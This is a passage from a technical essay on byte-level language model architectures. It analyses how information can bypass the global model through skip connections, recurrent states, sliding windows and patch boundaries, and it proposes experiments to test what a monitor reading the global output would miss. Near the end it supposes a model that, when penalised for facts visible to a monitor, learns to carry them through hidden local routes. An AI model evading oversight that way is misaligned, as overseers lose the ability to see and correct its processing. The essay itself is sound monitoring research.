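Tasks that require copying letters from earlier text are a good place to look for use of the bypass. In CUTE, a benchmark of character-level tasks, the 8B BLT model spelled words correctly 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for a Llama 3 model trained on the same data. BLT's decoder can read the letters of a nearby word directly, which could explain its success. But BLT also builds its patch vectors from bytes, so the global output could contain the spelling too. Finding out which route the model uses would require blocking one of them.

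Repeated phrases may give the decoder more opportunities to copy directly. BLT starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, and a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has appeared. In a multiple-choice question shown by Pagnoni and colleagues, four answers share wording that is split into many short patches the first time and very long ones the next three times. The global model therefore runs less often on the later copies, while the decoder can still read the first copy if it is within its attention window. They thought these long patches might harm reasoning, so they changed the patching rule for their 8B model to reduce the effect.

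These long patches would be a good test of how much the decoder depends on its direct access to earlier text. An experimenter could hold the global outputs and patch boundaries fixed, change one letter in the first copy of the phrase, and measure how the predictions for the later copies change. Any effect would have to come through the bypass. If the experimenter also held the encoder states for the later copies fixed, any remaining effect would have to come through the decoder's self-attention.

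### Changes that would restore the cut

A designer could make BLT's global output a cut without giving up the encoder's window or its n-grams. This would take four changes or checks:

1. Stop the decoder's self-attention at the patch boundary. The mask has to group positions by the byte they predict, not the byte they read. The space at the end of "cat " belongs with "sat.", because the decoder uses it to predict the "s". BLT's cross-attention already groups positions this way.
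2. Replace that space with a fixed start vector, as in the strict wiring.
3. Start the decoder from plain byte embeddings, as Kallini and colleagues describe, so that the encoder's states no longer go to the decoder.
4. Limit the decoder's cross-attention to a single global output. This is the default in Meta's code, but a different setting can undo it.

The decoder for "sat." would then receive g3, the start vector, and the embeddings of "s", "a" and "t". The encoder could still combine bytes from different patches, because its output would go only to the global model.

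The designer could keep the skip connection by confining the encoder instead, stopping its attention at the patch boundary and dropping every n-gram that crosses it. The start vector and the limits on the decoder would still be necessary. With four-byte patches, only three of each patch's 24 n-gram lookups would remain, two at the last byte and one at the byte before it. In return, each patch vector would contain information only about its own patch.

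Either set of changes would probably require retraining the model, because the released weights were trained with the bypass in place. None of the ablations shows how much the changes would increase bits per byte. The increase from 0.826 to 0.850 bits per byte without n-grams is not an estimate of this effect, because the first design keeps n-grams in the encoder and both designs also restrict attention.

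In either design, earlier text would still influence where patches begin and end, because BLT's auxiliary language model uses that text to set the boundaries. The boundaries determine which bytes the decoder can read and when it receives a new global output.

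## Recurrent layers, skip connections and patch boundaries that depend on earlier text

In the published Byte Latent Transformer, information that bypasses the global model can travel only as far as the stacked attention windows reach. H-Net and Bolmo have no such limit because the recurrent layers in their local modules carry a state from the first byte of the text to the last. In several models, where a patch begins also depends on earlier text, so the position of a boundary can give the decoder a little information about that text even if the decoder is otherwise confined to its patch.

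### How a state of fixed size covers the whole text

A recurrent layer reads the bytes in order and updates a single state, whereas attention stores a separate entry for each position. H-Net uses a recurrent layer called Mamba-2, whose update has roughly this form:

s(t) = a(t) s(t − 1) + u(t)

The term u(t) is what the layer adds to the state at position t, and a(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state remains. The layer computes both from its input at t and then derives its output from s(t). Substituting the formula into itself gives

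s(t) = u(t) + a(t) u(t − 1) + a(t) a(t − 1) u(t − 2) + …

Every earlier byte contributes a term to this sum, so the receptive field is the whole text unless some a(t) is exactly zero. If a(t) is always 0.99, a byte's contribution shrinks to 37 percent after 100 steps and to 0.004 percent after 1,000. If a(t) is always 0.999, the contribution takes 1,000 steps to shrink to 37 percent. Because a(t) depends on the input, a trained layer can keep a(t) close to 1 during unimportant text and lower it when the old contents are no longer useful.

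A recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, but it can be large. With the default settings of the published Mamba-2 code, a layer as wide as those in H-Net's local modules has a state of 262,144 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the global output of the smaller H-Net models. However, the layer adds all the contributions to its state together, which makes any one of them harder to recover exactly. Hwang and colleagues note that recurrent models are more efficient but less precise at retrieval.

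Recurrence causes a bypass only if the state survives the patch boundary, as it does in H-Net but not in Egli and colleagues' models.

### Two bypasses in H-Net

The smaller one-stage H-Net has four Mamba-2 layers in the encoder, 22 transformer layers in the global model and four Mamba-2 layers in the decoder. A small component called the router places the patch boundaries. The global model receives only one encoder state per patch, the state at the boundary byte.

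Suppose the router picks the spaces in "the cat sat." The encoder state at the second space has to summarize "cat ", because the global model receives nothing from the positions of the three letters. That state can also contain information about "the ", since the recurrence doesn't restart. This early mixing would leave the cut intact on its own.

The bypass comes from the formula for the decoder's input:

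decoder input(t) = upsampled global output(t) + Linear(encoder state(t))

Upsampling repeats a global output at every position until the next boundary. The second term is a skip connection, in which a learned matrix converts the encoder state at each byte and adds it to the decoder's input. Since the encoder state can contain information from any earlier byte, this term alone gives the decoder access to the whole text:

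"the " → encoder state for "a" → local decoder → "t"

The decoder's own recurrence is a second bypass, also with no length limit. It carries forward what the decoder received both through the skip connection and from older global outputs.

Hwang and colleagues included the skip connection to pass fine-grained information to the decoder. They also normalize the output of each module, because the many layers of the global model would otherwise produce values so large that the encoder's contribution would have little effect. The skip connection's matrix starts close to zero, so the model has to learn to use the connection.

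To confine H-Net's decoder, a designer would have to remove the skip connection, add byte embeddings to the decoder and restart its state at each boundary. The decoder has no byte embeddings of its own, so without the skip connection it would receive the same vector at every position in a patch and nothing about the patch's earlier bytes.

### Blending the global outputs

Before upsampling, H-Net's smoothing module blends each global output with the ones before it:

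blended(k) = P(k) · output(k) + (1 − P(k)) · blended(k − 1)

P(k) is the router's score for the boundary that starts patch k. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the router places a boundary only where the score is at least 0.5, so the newest output always has at least half the weight. If every score were 0.5, the newest output would have 50 percent of the weight, the one before it 25 percent and the one before that 12.5 percent.

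The blend exists mainly to make training possible, because a boundary is a yes-or-no decision that training can't adjust in small steps. The blend makes the decoder's input depend smoothly on the scores. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending module, the average patch length fluctuated severely during training and predictions became much worse.

Every vector that smoothing blends is a global output, so smoothing doesn't create a route around the global model. But a fact missing from the newest output can still reach the decoder from an older one, so a monitor should read the blended vector. In H-Net, the monitor can ignore the last 512 of that vector's 1,536 numbers, because the decoder is narrower than the global model and receives only the first 1,024.

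A two-stage H-Net uses a second, smaller H-Net as its global model. Each level has its own encoder, decoder and skip connection, so a monitor on the innermost network would miss information that passes through the skip connection at either level.

Both tests described earlier can mislead an inspector here. During generation, the software keeps the states of the local layers, the router's latest key and the latest blended output. None of these grows with the text, so an inspector looking for a growing cache in the local modules would not find one.

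The other test holds the global outputs fixed and changes an earlier byte. In H-Net, that change can move the boundaries, and those outputs would then no longer match the patches. The tester should first hold the boundaries fixed as well, to isolate the effects of the skip connection and the recurrence, and then repeat the test with the boundaries free to move.

### Why H-Net uses recurrent layers

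Hwang and colleagues compared four combinations of layers for the encoder and decoder, training one-stage models on 36 billion tokens of educational web text. One transformer layer has about as many parameters as two Mamba-2 layers, so they swapped one for two to keep the model about the same size. Transformer layers alone did by far the worst, even though they used more computation. Results improved with each increase in the share of Mamba-2 layers, and Mamba-2 alone did best.

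The paper plots these results as curves. The closest numbers in its tables are for SpaceByte, which has transformer layers in its local modules, and a modified version with Mamba-2 layers. SpaceByte scored 0.791 bits per byte, and the modified version scored 0.760. The two used about the same computation, but the modified version also had different layer counts and widths, and 850 million parameters instead of 570 million.

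*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* has a cleaner comparison for the encoder alone. It converted Qwen-3 4B, a token-based model, to bytes with either a Mamba-2 encoder or a transformer encoder of equivalent size. When the original tokenizer supplied the patch boundaries, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, the Mamba-2 version scored 70.2 percent and the transformer version 31.3 percent.

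The evidence suggests that unlimited reach does not explain the advantage. H-Net's local transformer layers have windows of 1,024 bytes, so two in the encoder and two in the decoder can together reach back 4 × 1,023 = 4,092 bytes, about half of each training text.

Hwang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with tokens instead of bytes as input, and Mamba-2 layers still helped. They concluded that recurrent layers are better at compressing several inputs into one vector, which H-Net's encoder has to do for every patch. The advantage may not hold for all data. On DNA sequences, replacing one of the encoder's four Mamba-2 layers with a transformer layer lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.722 to 2.705.

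None of these experiments measures the value of carrying the state across patch boundaries. An experiment could measure it by keeping the Mamba-2 layers but restarting their states at each patch. In the encoder, the restart would have to come just after the boundary byte, because a restart just before it would leave each patch vector with information about only that byte.

### Bolmo

Bolmo's local encoder has one mLSTM layer and its local decoder has four. mLSTM is another recurrent layer with a fixed-size state, and Minixhofer and colleagues chose it because it generates text faster than similar layers. As in H-Net, the decoder's input is the global model's latest output plus a linear map of the encoder's state for the current byte. Bolmo therefore has the same two bypasses as H-Net, and both can carry information from any earlier point in the text.

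Bolmo also has a short-range connection like the n-gram tables in BLT. It finds the longest token in the original model's vocabulary that ends at each byte, and adds that token's embedding to the byte's embedding. If the patches are "flower" and "bed", the longest match at the "b" might be "erb", which begins in the previous patch. The skip connection would pass this information to the decoder even without recurrence.

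Bolmo handles boundaries differently from H-Net. While it reads a prompt, its boundary predictor looks one byte ahead, because ordinary tokenizers also use later text to decide where a token ends. During generation there is no later byte to look at, so the decoder predicts the boundaries. It chooses from 512 symbols instead of 256, because each byte has two versions, one of which marks the end of a patch. Boundaries in generated text are therefore part of the model's output, and an overseer can record them.

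### ByteFlow Net and the U-Net family

*ByteFlow* (Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteFlow Net, which has no recurrent layers. Its local modules combine sliding-window attention with short causal convolutions that each reach three bytes back. Each layer has one attention step and two convolutions, so with a window of W it extends the reach by (W − 1) + 6 bytes. The paper doesn't give W for ByteFlow Net, but it gives a local window of 512 for a competing model that the team trained. With that value, each layer would add 517 bytes.

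The decoder's input is again the sum of two parts, the encoder state, added without a linear map, and a transformed global output. ByteFlow Net therefore has a bypass whose reach is limited by its windows, like BLT's. The convolutions extend that reach only slightly, but removing them lowered the smaller version's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.9 to 49.0 percent.

Hwang and colleagues group several such models under the name autoregressive U-Nets. The original U-Net, a network for medical images, shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with skip connections between stages of equal size to restore the detail lost in shrinking. Hourglass applied the same plan to text in 2021. It runs some layers at full length before shortening the sequence, then adds their output to the re-expanded sequence. This line of models has therefore had bypasses from the start, and MEGABYTE's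 basic form is the exception.

The smallest version of AU-Net (2025) has two levels and closely resembles SpaceByte. Larger versions add levels that each merge pairs of units from the level below. Like other U-Nets, AU-Net has a skip connection at each level, so information can reach the output without passing through the deepest network. Adding levels creates more of these routes, and a monitor on the deepest network alone then covers a smaller share of the processing.

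### Two decoders with different reach

The multi-byte prediction model that Owodunni and colleagues introduced in August 2026 has two decoders. The one that predicts the next byte receives the global model's output and the encoder's state for each byte. Because the encoder attends to all earlier text, information from anywhere earlier in the model's 4,096-byte context can reach this decoder without passing through the global model.

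The other decoder predicts several further bytes at once. At first sight it looks almost confined, because each position can attend only to its own patch and the previous one. The decoder's input contains only a global output and the previous patch's vector, with no byte-level encoder states.

But that patch vector is an average of encoder states, which can contain information from anywhere in the earlier text. The vector reaches the decoder through a skip connection that bypasses the global model. The decoder can therefore receive information from positions that the mask prevents it from reading directly.

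This decoder would be easier to confine than the others in this section because it doesn't read the current patch's bytes. A designer would only need to remove the skip connection and stop the attention at the patch boundary. But the next-byte decoder would still have its bypass around the global model, and the model always accepts that decoder's prediction for the first byte of each group.

### What decides where a patch begins

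Restricting the decoder to one global output, a fixed start vector and the bytes of its own patch closes every route described so far. However, the position where that patch begins may still depend on earlier text.

| Boundary rule | Text that can affect a boundary |
|---|---|
| Fixed patch length | None |
| Spaces and similar characters | The last few bytes |
| BLT's entropy model | Up to 7,154 earlier bytes, or the current line |
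| H-Net's router | All earlier text |
| Bolmo, when reading a prompt | All earlier text and one later byte |
| ByteFlow Net, during training | The whole text, including later bytes |

Fixed-length patches have the same boundaries in every text, so the boundaries carry no information about the text. A rule based on spaces depends only on nearby characters.

BLT's entropy model, the auxiliary language model described earlier, computes the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction for each next byte. Its stacked windows reach back 7,154 bytes. In the large training run that used entropy-based patches, Pagnoni and colleagues reset the model's context at each newline, which limits this reach to the current line. They also note that a lookup table can replace the entropy model if the model's receptive field is small enough, and illustrate a version that uses only two bytes of context.

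H-Net's router compares the encoder states of neighbouring bytes:

p(t) = ½ (1 − cosine of the angle between q(t) and k(t − 1))

Here q(t) and k(t − 1) are learned projections of the states at positions t and t − 1. The router places a boundary when p(t) is at least 0.5, which happens when the angle between the two vectors is at least 90 degrees. The formula uses only two positions, but recurrent layers produce both states, so any earlier byte can affect the result.

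To choose patch boundaries, ByteFlow Net scores each position by its coding rate, an estimate of how much new information the position's encoder state adds to all the states before it. The score therefore depends on the whole earlier text, even though the encoder uses windows. During training, the model selects the 3,200 highest-scoring positions out of 8,192. If the end of a text is full of new information, the model selects fewer positions near the beginning, so early boundaries can carry information about later text. Deng and colleagues write that causal masks prevent predictions from accessing future bytes, but the masks do not hide which positions were selected.

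They also tested an approximation that needs less computation and in effect scores each position by the size of its own encoder state. This removes the direct comparison with earlier states, and it raised the error only from 0.86 to 0.87 bits per byte. The model still ranks all positions in a text against one another, so later text could still affect earlier boundaries.

### How a boundary can carry information

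Suppose a version of BLT has a decoder confined to the patch and an entropy model that doesn't reset at newlines. One text begins "Anna owns a cat." and another begins "Anna owns a cat and a cow." A few hundred bytes later, both continue with "Anna feeds the c".

In the first text, the entropy model might give "a" a probability of 95 percent and "o" a probability of 5 percent. The entropy is then

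−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits.

In the second text, "a" and "o" might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the threshold is 0.6 bits, BLT starts a new patch after the "c" in the second text but not in the first.

In the first text, the decoder continues with its existing patch. The lack of a boundary is a sign that the next byte is easy to predict, so the decoder can give its best guess a higher probability. It can do this even if the global output contains nothing about Anna's animals:

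"Anna owns a cat." → entropy model → no new patch → local decoder → "a"

This path bypasses the global model. It carries only the information that the next byte was predictable to the entropy model, not which animal Anna owns. If the two sentences were on separate lines and the entropy model reset at newlines, the boundary would be the same in both texts and would give the decoder no information about the earlier sentence.

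In real text, such as the multiple-choice question described earlier, the length of a patch can similarly reveal that a phrase has occurred before.

### At most one bit per byte

The software makes one yes-or-no decision per byte, so boundaries can carry at most one bit per byte. If a fraction p of bytes start a patch, the limit is lower:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Patches that average 4.5 bytes give p = 0.22 and a limit of 0.76 bits per byte. For sixteen-byte patches the limit is 0.34.

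The amount of information about distant text is probably much smaller, because nearby bytes already predict most boundaries. Hwang and colleagues found that the one-stage H-Net places most of its boundaries at spaces and similar characters. In Bolmo's first training stage, the boundary predictor quickly learned to match the original tokenizer on more than 99 percent of bytes. Such tokenizers normally split each word separately, so distant text can matter only where the predictor disagrees with the tokenizer. If they disagree on 1 percent of bytes, this information is at most H(0.01) = 0.08 bits per byte.

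A patch-confined decoder also can't accumulate these bits. It starts afresh at every boundary, so the boundaries give it only the number of bytes since the last one. If patches have at most sixteen bytes, that number carries at most four bits. A password of eight random lower-case letters contains about 38 bits, so the decoder could not get the password from the boundaries at any single point.

The one-bit limit assumes that the decoder receives only the decision, not the score behind it. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that a continuous score could carry up to 16 bits. They were concerned that a predictor with access to the next byte could leak that byte through the score, but a score could also carry information about earlier text. H-Net's scores affect the decoder's input through the weights in the smoothing module. A monitor that reads the blended vector would capture this effect,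 because the scores don't otherwise affect the values the decoder receives.

### Whether so small a channel matters

The boundaries hardly matter for a monitor that looks for copied names, passwords or passages. They matter more if an overseer wants to prove that an earlier phrase can affect the decoder only through the global output, because one bit is enough to switch between two behaviours. The bits could also add up over a long answer. At 0.76 bits per byte, 1,000 bytes of output could in principle reveal 760 bits about the prompt, although the boundary rule would have to encode that information systematically.

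BLT's entropy model is unlikely to learn to place boundaries that carry useful information to the decoder. BLT trains it only to predict bytes and computes the boundaries during data loading, so the main model's prediction errors never adjust it. H-Net trains its router together with the decoder, so such boundaries could become more common during training. An additional training term controls the average number of boundaries but leaves the router free to choose their positions. This hardly matters in the published H-Net, because the decoder can already get the same information through much larger bypasses. It could matter in a future version that closed those bypasses but kept the learned router.

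Patch boundaries are much easier to monitor than a recurrent state because they are visible, discrete and few, and the software can record them with almost no overhead. The earlier derivation also still works if the monitor has the starting position of the current patch.

A simpler boundary rule can also remove most of the dependence on distant text. Hwang and colleagues compared three rules in the smaller version of their architecture. On English text, boundaries at spaces and learned boundaries both scored 0.755 bits per byte, while fixed six-byte patches scored 0.780. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, boundaries at spaces scored 0.748 and learned boundaries 0.703, but the model with learned boundaries also had a second stage.

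Deng and colleagues found a larger difference in English. ByteFlow Net scored 0.96 with fixed-length patches, 0.94 with boundaries at spaces and punctuation, 0.92 with their version of H-Net's rule, and 0.86 with boundaries chosen by coding rate (lower is better). Simple rules therefore did worse than learned ones in this model. How much a boundary rule that ignores distant text hurts performance seems to depend on both the language and the rest of the design.

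## How far local modules can reach and how far they do

Most published byte models let some information bypass the global model, though possibly only a little and over short distances. For sliding windows, some theory suggests that text more than about two windows back has almost no influence on the average prediction. In the Byte Latent Transformer, however, two windows cover about 1,000 bytes, or more than 200 patches. Experiments on token-based models also show that a fact can sometimes remain available after its source has left the window.

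### Effective receptive fields

The idea of measuring how much of a receptive field matters comes from image research. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) define the effective receptive field of an output as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on it. They measure a pixel's impact by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and they treat the impact as non-negligible for pixels within two standard deviations of the centre.

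A convolutional network combines each position with its neighbours in every layer. If every layer gives equal weight to its inputs, the impact of a pixel depends on how many paths lead from it to the output. With two inputs per layer and four layers, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. The middle pixel therefore has six times the impact of a pixel at the edge.

With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. If each layer combines three positions, the effective field covers about half of the 21 positions within reach after ten layers, but only a quarter of the 81 within reach after forty.

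Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field grew during training on two image tasks. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the field's size, and a measurement on one trained network may not apply to another with the same architecture.

### Repeated averaging in stacked windows

Guangxuan Xiao applied similar reasoning to sliding-window attention. According to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective receptive field is proportional to the window W "regardless of depth", although the nominal one is proportional to the number of layers times W. The argument has two steps, one for averaging and one for residual connections, and the blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through both.

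The first step leaves out residual connections and assumes that each position gives equal weight to all W positions in its window. Let P(l, d) be the share of a state's influence that comes from d positions back after l layers. Then

P(l, d) = [P(l − 1, d) + P(l − 1, d − 1) + … + P(l − 1, d − W + 1)] / W

In effect, information makes a random hop of 0 to W − 1 positions in every layer. The total distance after L layers is the sum of these hops, and its distribution approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29 W√L. The blog post uses twice this figure, 0.58 W√L, as the effective range.

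But this figure measures the curve's width, not how far back it lies. In an image, the window extends equally in all directions, so the curve's centre stays in place, whereas a causal window extends only backwards, so each layer moves the centre back by (W − 1)/2 positions. After L layers, the centre is L(W − 1)/2 positions back, which is half the nominal reach.

If each layer averaged evenly over its window, the influence in the 1B version of BLT, with ten local layers and a 512-byte window, would be centred 2,555 bytes back, with a standard deviation of 467 bytes. About 95 percent of it would come from 1,600 to 3,500 bytes back, and almost none from the latest word. No useful language model could work like this, so averaging alone doesn't explain a short reach.

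*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without assuming equal weights. In a sliding-window network without residual connections, influence concentrates on the first token as the number of layers grows. A smaller window slows this but doesn't prevent it.

### What residual connections change

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each state keeps much of what it already contained. Xiao's argument represents this as a weighted average:

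new state = α · old state + (1 − α) · average over the window

The blog post puts α at 0.9 to 0.99. Information from d positions back needs at least d/W hops through attention, and each hop multiplies its influence by 1 − α. The influence therefore shrinks roughly as

(1 − α)^(d/W)

The influence falls to 1 percent after two windows if α is 0.9, and after one and a half windows if α is 0.95. *Stacking SWA Notes*, another summary of the argument, adds that the practical limit depends on how small an influence one is willing to ignore. If α is 0.9 and influence below 0.1 percent is ignored, the limit is three windows.

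This formula leaves out the number of layers, L, which matters because the hops can happen in any of them. For example, two hops in a ten-layer network can happen in 45 different pairs of layers. Under the argument's assumptions, the average number of hops is L(1 − α), which grows with depth, so "regardless of depth" is too strong. With 100 layers and α at 0.9, information would make ten hops on average, and the centre of its influence would be about five windows back.

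The local modules of byte models have few layers, though, which helps the defender. In the full calculation with ten layers, a 512-byte window and α at 0.9, 16 percent of the influence comes from more than one window back, 1.6 percent from more than two and 0.1 percent from more than three. The nominal reach of 5,117 bytes would then be about five times the distance that matters on average.

All these figures are based on equal attention weights, but trained attention can put nearly all its weight on a single matching position, which dilutes the information much less at each hop. A small influence can also be enough to carry a fact. If a component makes up 1 percent of a state and nothing else in the state interferes with it, a later layer can pick out and amplify it.

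Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar model of influence on ten trained language models with full attention. They measured the weight of the attention branch in each layer instead of assuming it. They compared the predicted influence of each position with the influence they found by making small changes to the input and by blanking out one token at a time. On a scale where 1 means that all the influence was at the wrong end of the text, the average error was 0.09. When the attention weight was fixed at one half, the error was 0.60.

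So a model with realistic residual connections describes average influence well. But for five of the ten language models, Herasimchyk and colleagues made their predictions without using the content of the text. Those predictions can't show when a language model looks up one particular word from far back, which is what matters for a bypass.

### Facts that outlast the window

In the secret-code experiment described earlier, DeLise and Cromelin compared three ways of running five models:

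- With a rolling cache, the model read the whole prompt and kept the keys and values it had computed for the latest 512 positions.
- With the last window only, it computed everything afresh from the final 512 tokens.
- With the full prompt, it could use all of the text its design allows.

The code was always a single token, and the model was correct if it ranked the code above three alternatives. Once the code was outside the last 512 tokens, the models that saw only those tokens did no better than guessing, while accuracy with the full prompt stayed near 100 percent. The table shows accuracy with the rolling cache, in percent, over 100 trials each. The short definition was "The secret code is:" and the long one used more words.

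| Model | Short definition, just past the cache | Long definition, just past the cache | Long definition, eight tokens further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | 30 | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 35 | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

These distances are barely more than one window, and Xiao's argument still allows some influence at that range. A third experiment went further. Its prompt first said that the secret code would follow a certain marker. The marker and code came after 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler and were followed by more filler and the question. In the hardest trials, at least 512 tokens separated the instruction from the marker, and the code was 32 to 256 tokens past the edge of the cache.

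In these trials, the instruction came two to three and a half windows before the question. Muse Glimmer still chose correctly in 62.9 percent of them and Mistral in 39.9 percent, while the other three models stayed close to 25 percent. These results may overstate how far the instruction travelled, because a code after an odd marker stands out from filler, and a model might retain the code without retaining the instruction.

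The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer both use sliding windows, which suggests that training with windows teaches a model to pass information along. DeLise and Cromelin point out that the models also differ in size, data and precision, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Another result for Mistral suggests the opposite. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested Mistral 7B v0.1 with its native 4,096-token window, which gives a nominal reach of about 131,000 tokens. Retrieval stopped between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly at the edge of the window. The two studies used different tasks, and ranking four one-token answers may require only a little information about the right one. Mistral may also relay information better over 512 tokens than over 4,096.

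In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) restricted Llama 3.1 8B to a 128-token window, with only the first four tokens always visible, and tested whether it could find a fact hidden in a longer text. In one version of the task, it succeeded every time with texts of about 500 tokens, but only 33.0 percent of the time at 1,000 tokens, 22.8 percent at 2,000 and 9.2 percent at 4,000. The window covered only about a quarter of the shortest texts, so unless the fact was always near the end, the model must have relayed it across more than one window.

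These results support a steep decline with distance but no fixed limit at one or two windows. They come from models with many more layers than a byte model's decoder, so a byte model may relay facts less well. The argument makes little difference to LOCAL64's reach, because its decoder has only two layers and a nominal reach of 127 bytes, or about two windows. The argument doesn't apply to the recurrent layers of H-Net and Bolmo, or to versions of BLT whose decoder attends to all earlier bytes.

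A decoder can read earlier text within one window in a single attention step, and this theory does not imply that such a step carries little information.

### Bytes drafted without a new global step

Self-speculation, a method from Kallini and colleagues, comes close to testing how well a byte-level decoder works without a fresh global output. BLT's decoder continues past the patch boundary until it has drafted k bytes, using the last available global output for all of them.

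The full model then processes the draft and predicts the byte at each position. The software accepts the drafted bytes up to the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched byte with the full model's prediction. Because the models in these tests always output the most probable byte, the final text is the same as in ordinary generation, so the method can't lower task performance.

The table shows the percentage of drafted bytes that the full model accepted, for models with about three billion parameters. HumanEval and MBPP are programming benchmarks.

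| Task | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | Cost saved at k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 94.9 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 62% |
| German to English | 95.7 | 87.8 | 70.2 | 59% |
| HumanEval | 98.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 63% |
| MBPP | 98.2 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 77% |

These rates include bytes drafted before the first patch boundary, for which the decoder would have used the same global output anyway. But on MBPP, the full model accepted an average of 13.5 bytes from each 16-byte draft, and patches in these models have at most eight bytes. So on average, at least five of the accepted bytes came after the point where ordinary generation would have refreshed the global output.

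The rates also understate how often the two predictions agree, because one mismatch discards the rest of the draft even if later bytes would have matched.

The reductions are estimates of how much less data the hardware must load to read the model's weights, not measured times. The 77 percent reduction on MBPP is large partly because ordinary generation ran the global model 222 times for 256 bytes, although patches average four bytes, which would mean about 64 runs. Drafting lowered the number to 37. Compared with 64 runs, the same formula would give a reduction of about 30 percent.

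The experiment shows that BLT can often write later patches with an old global output and local context, but not which of the two matters more. The old output depends on all the text before the draft and may already contain a good prediction of the next few words. The decoder can also directly read the earlier text and the bytes it has just drafted.

A related model in the same study removes one of these sources in its fastest setting, where it predicts a block of 16 masked bytes all at once, so no prediction can use another drafted byte. In a version with the same number of parameters, the full model accepted 72 percent of these bytes on MBPP and 60 percent in French-to-English translation. Those predictions had to come from the old global output and the text before the block, but how much each contributed is unknown.

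A small change to self-speculation would help show how much the decoder relies on the global output. An experimenter could give the decoder a global output from an unrelated text during drafting, while the full model checks the draft as usual. If the acceptance rate hardly fell, the decoder must have been relying mainly on its direct access to earlier text. A sharp fall would mean the old global output was essential, though the decoder might also have needed local context.

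### The missing experiment

The ablations of MEGABYTE, BLT and H-Net described earlier compare separately trained models. None of them blocks one route at a time in a single trained model, and it is unclear whether anyone has done this for a byte model.

BLT is well suited to such a test because, in the 2024 design, its decoder has only two kinds of input that depend on earlier text once the patch boundaries are fixed. These are the encoder's byte states and the global outputs. An experimenter could replace a short stretch of text at a chosen distance before the predicted byte, run the encoder and the global model on both versions, and then run the decoder with each combination of inputs:

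| Run | Encoder states | Global outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original text | Original text |
| Local route altered | Altered text | Original text |
| Global route altered | Original text | Altered text |
| Both altered | Altered text | Altered text |

Each run measures the loss, the number of bits needed to encode the correct next byte. All four runs are necessary because the two routes may carry the same fact. Suppose the loss is 0.5 bits in the intact run, 0.6 bits when either route alone is altered, and 4.5 bits when both are. The local route can then supply the whole fact when the global route is altered, but altering only the local route would suggest that it hardly matters.

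Replacing text is safer than deleting it or masking attention. Many transformers put surplus attention on the first few tokens, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues describe a catastrophic drop in performance when a window moves past those tokens. A higher loss after masking could therefore come from this disruption rather than from missing information.

A fact can also reach the decoder through older global outputs, so the experimenter should run another comparison, keeping the newest output from the original text and taking only the older ones from the altered text. This would show how much a monitor that reads only the newest output could miss.

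Repeating the runs at different distances would test the defender's claim. For the 1B model, useful distances would include 8, 64, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 bytes. If Xiao's estimate is right, the effect of altering the local route should drop sharply between 512 and 1,024 bytes. Beyond the nominal reach of 5,117 bytes, the effect should be exactly zero, so a nonzero result there would suggest a bug in the code.

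A model can predict most bytes in ordinary text without using any particular distant phrase, so the test should also include texts in which later bytes depend on an earlier fact, such as a code or an unusual name.

Finally, the experimenter should train a second model on the same data without the local route. Comparing its loss with the first model's shows how much performance a designer would give up by removing the route. This can differ greatly from the effect of altering the route in the first model, which shows how much that model relies on it. If altering the route raised the first model's loss by 0.05 bits per byte, but the second model's loss was only 0.005 bits per byte higher than the unaltered first model's, the first model would be using a bypass that it could have learned to do without.

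### Why a low average would not be enough

The local route could carry information that matters in rare cases even if it has little influence on average. Suppose a model uses this route to copy a password of 16 random lower-case letters once every 100,000 bytes. Each letter contains 4.7 bits, so the route saves about 75 bits in total. That averages to less than 0.001 bits per byte, too small to see in results reported to the usual three decimal places.

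Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a window of only 64 tokens, kept 99 percent of its average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But its score fell from 75.6 percent to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that requires the model to write out its reasoning. The multiple-choice average therefore did not show how much the model relied on text from more than 64 tokens back.

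A measurement on one model is also weak evidence about a model trained under different conditions. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) studied models that combine sliding-window attention with recurrent layers. Longer windows did not improve performance on long texts. With short windows, the models relied less on attention and learned to use their recurrent memory better. The recurrent layers could carry long-range information in either case, but how much they did depended on the length of the attention window during training.

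The same could happen with a bypass around the global model. If developers penalised a model whenever a given fact was detectable in its global output, the model could reduce the penalty by carrying the fact through its local modules. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a model with such a penalty and repeating the four runs. If altering the local route then raised the loss much more than before, the penalty would have moved the fact into that route.

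## What a guaranteed bottleneck would let a monitor see

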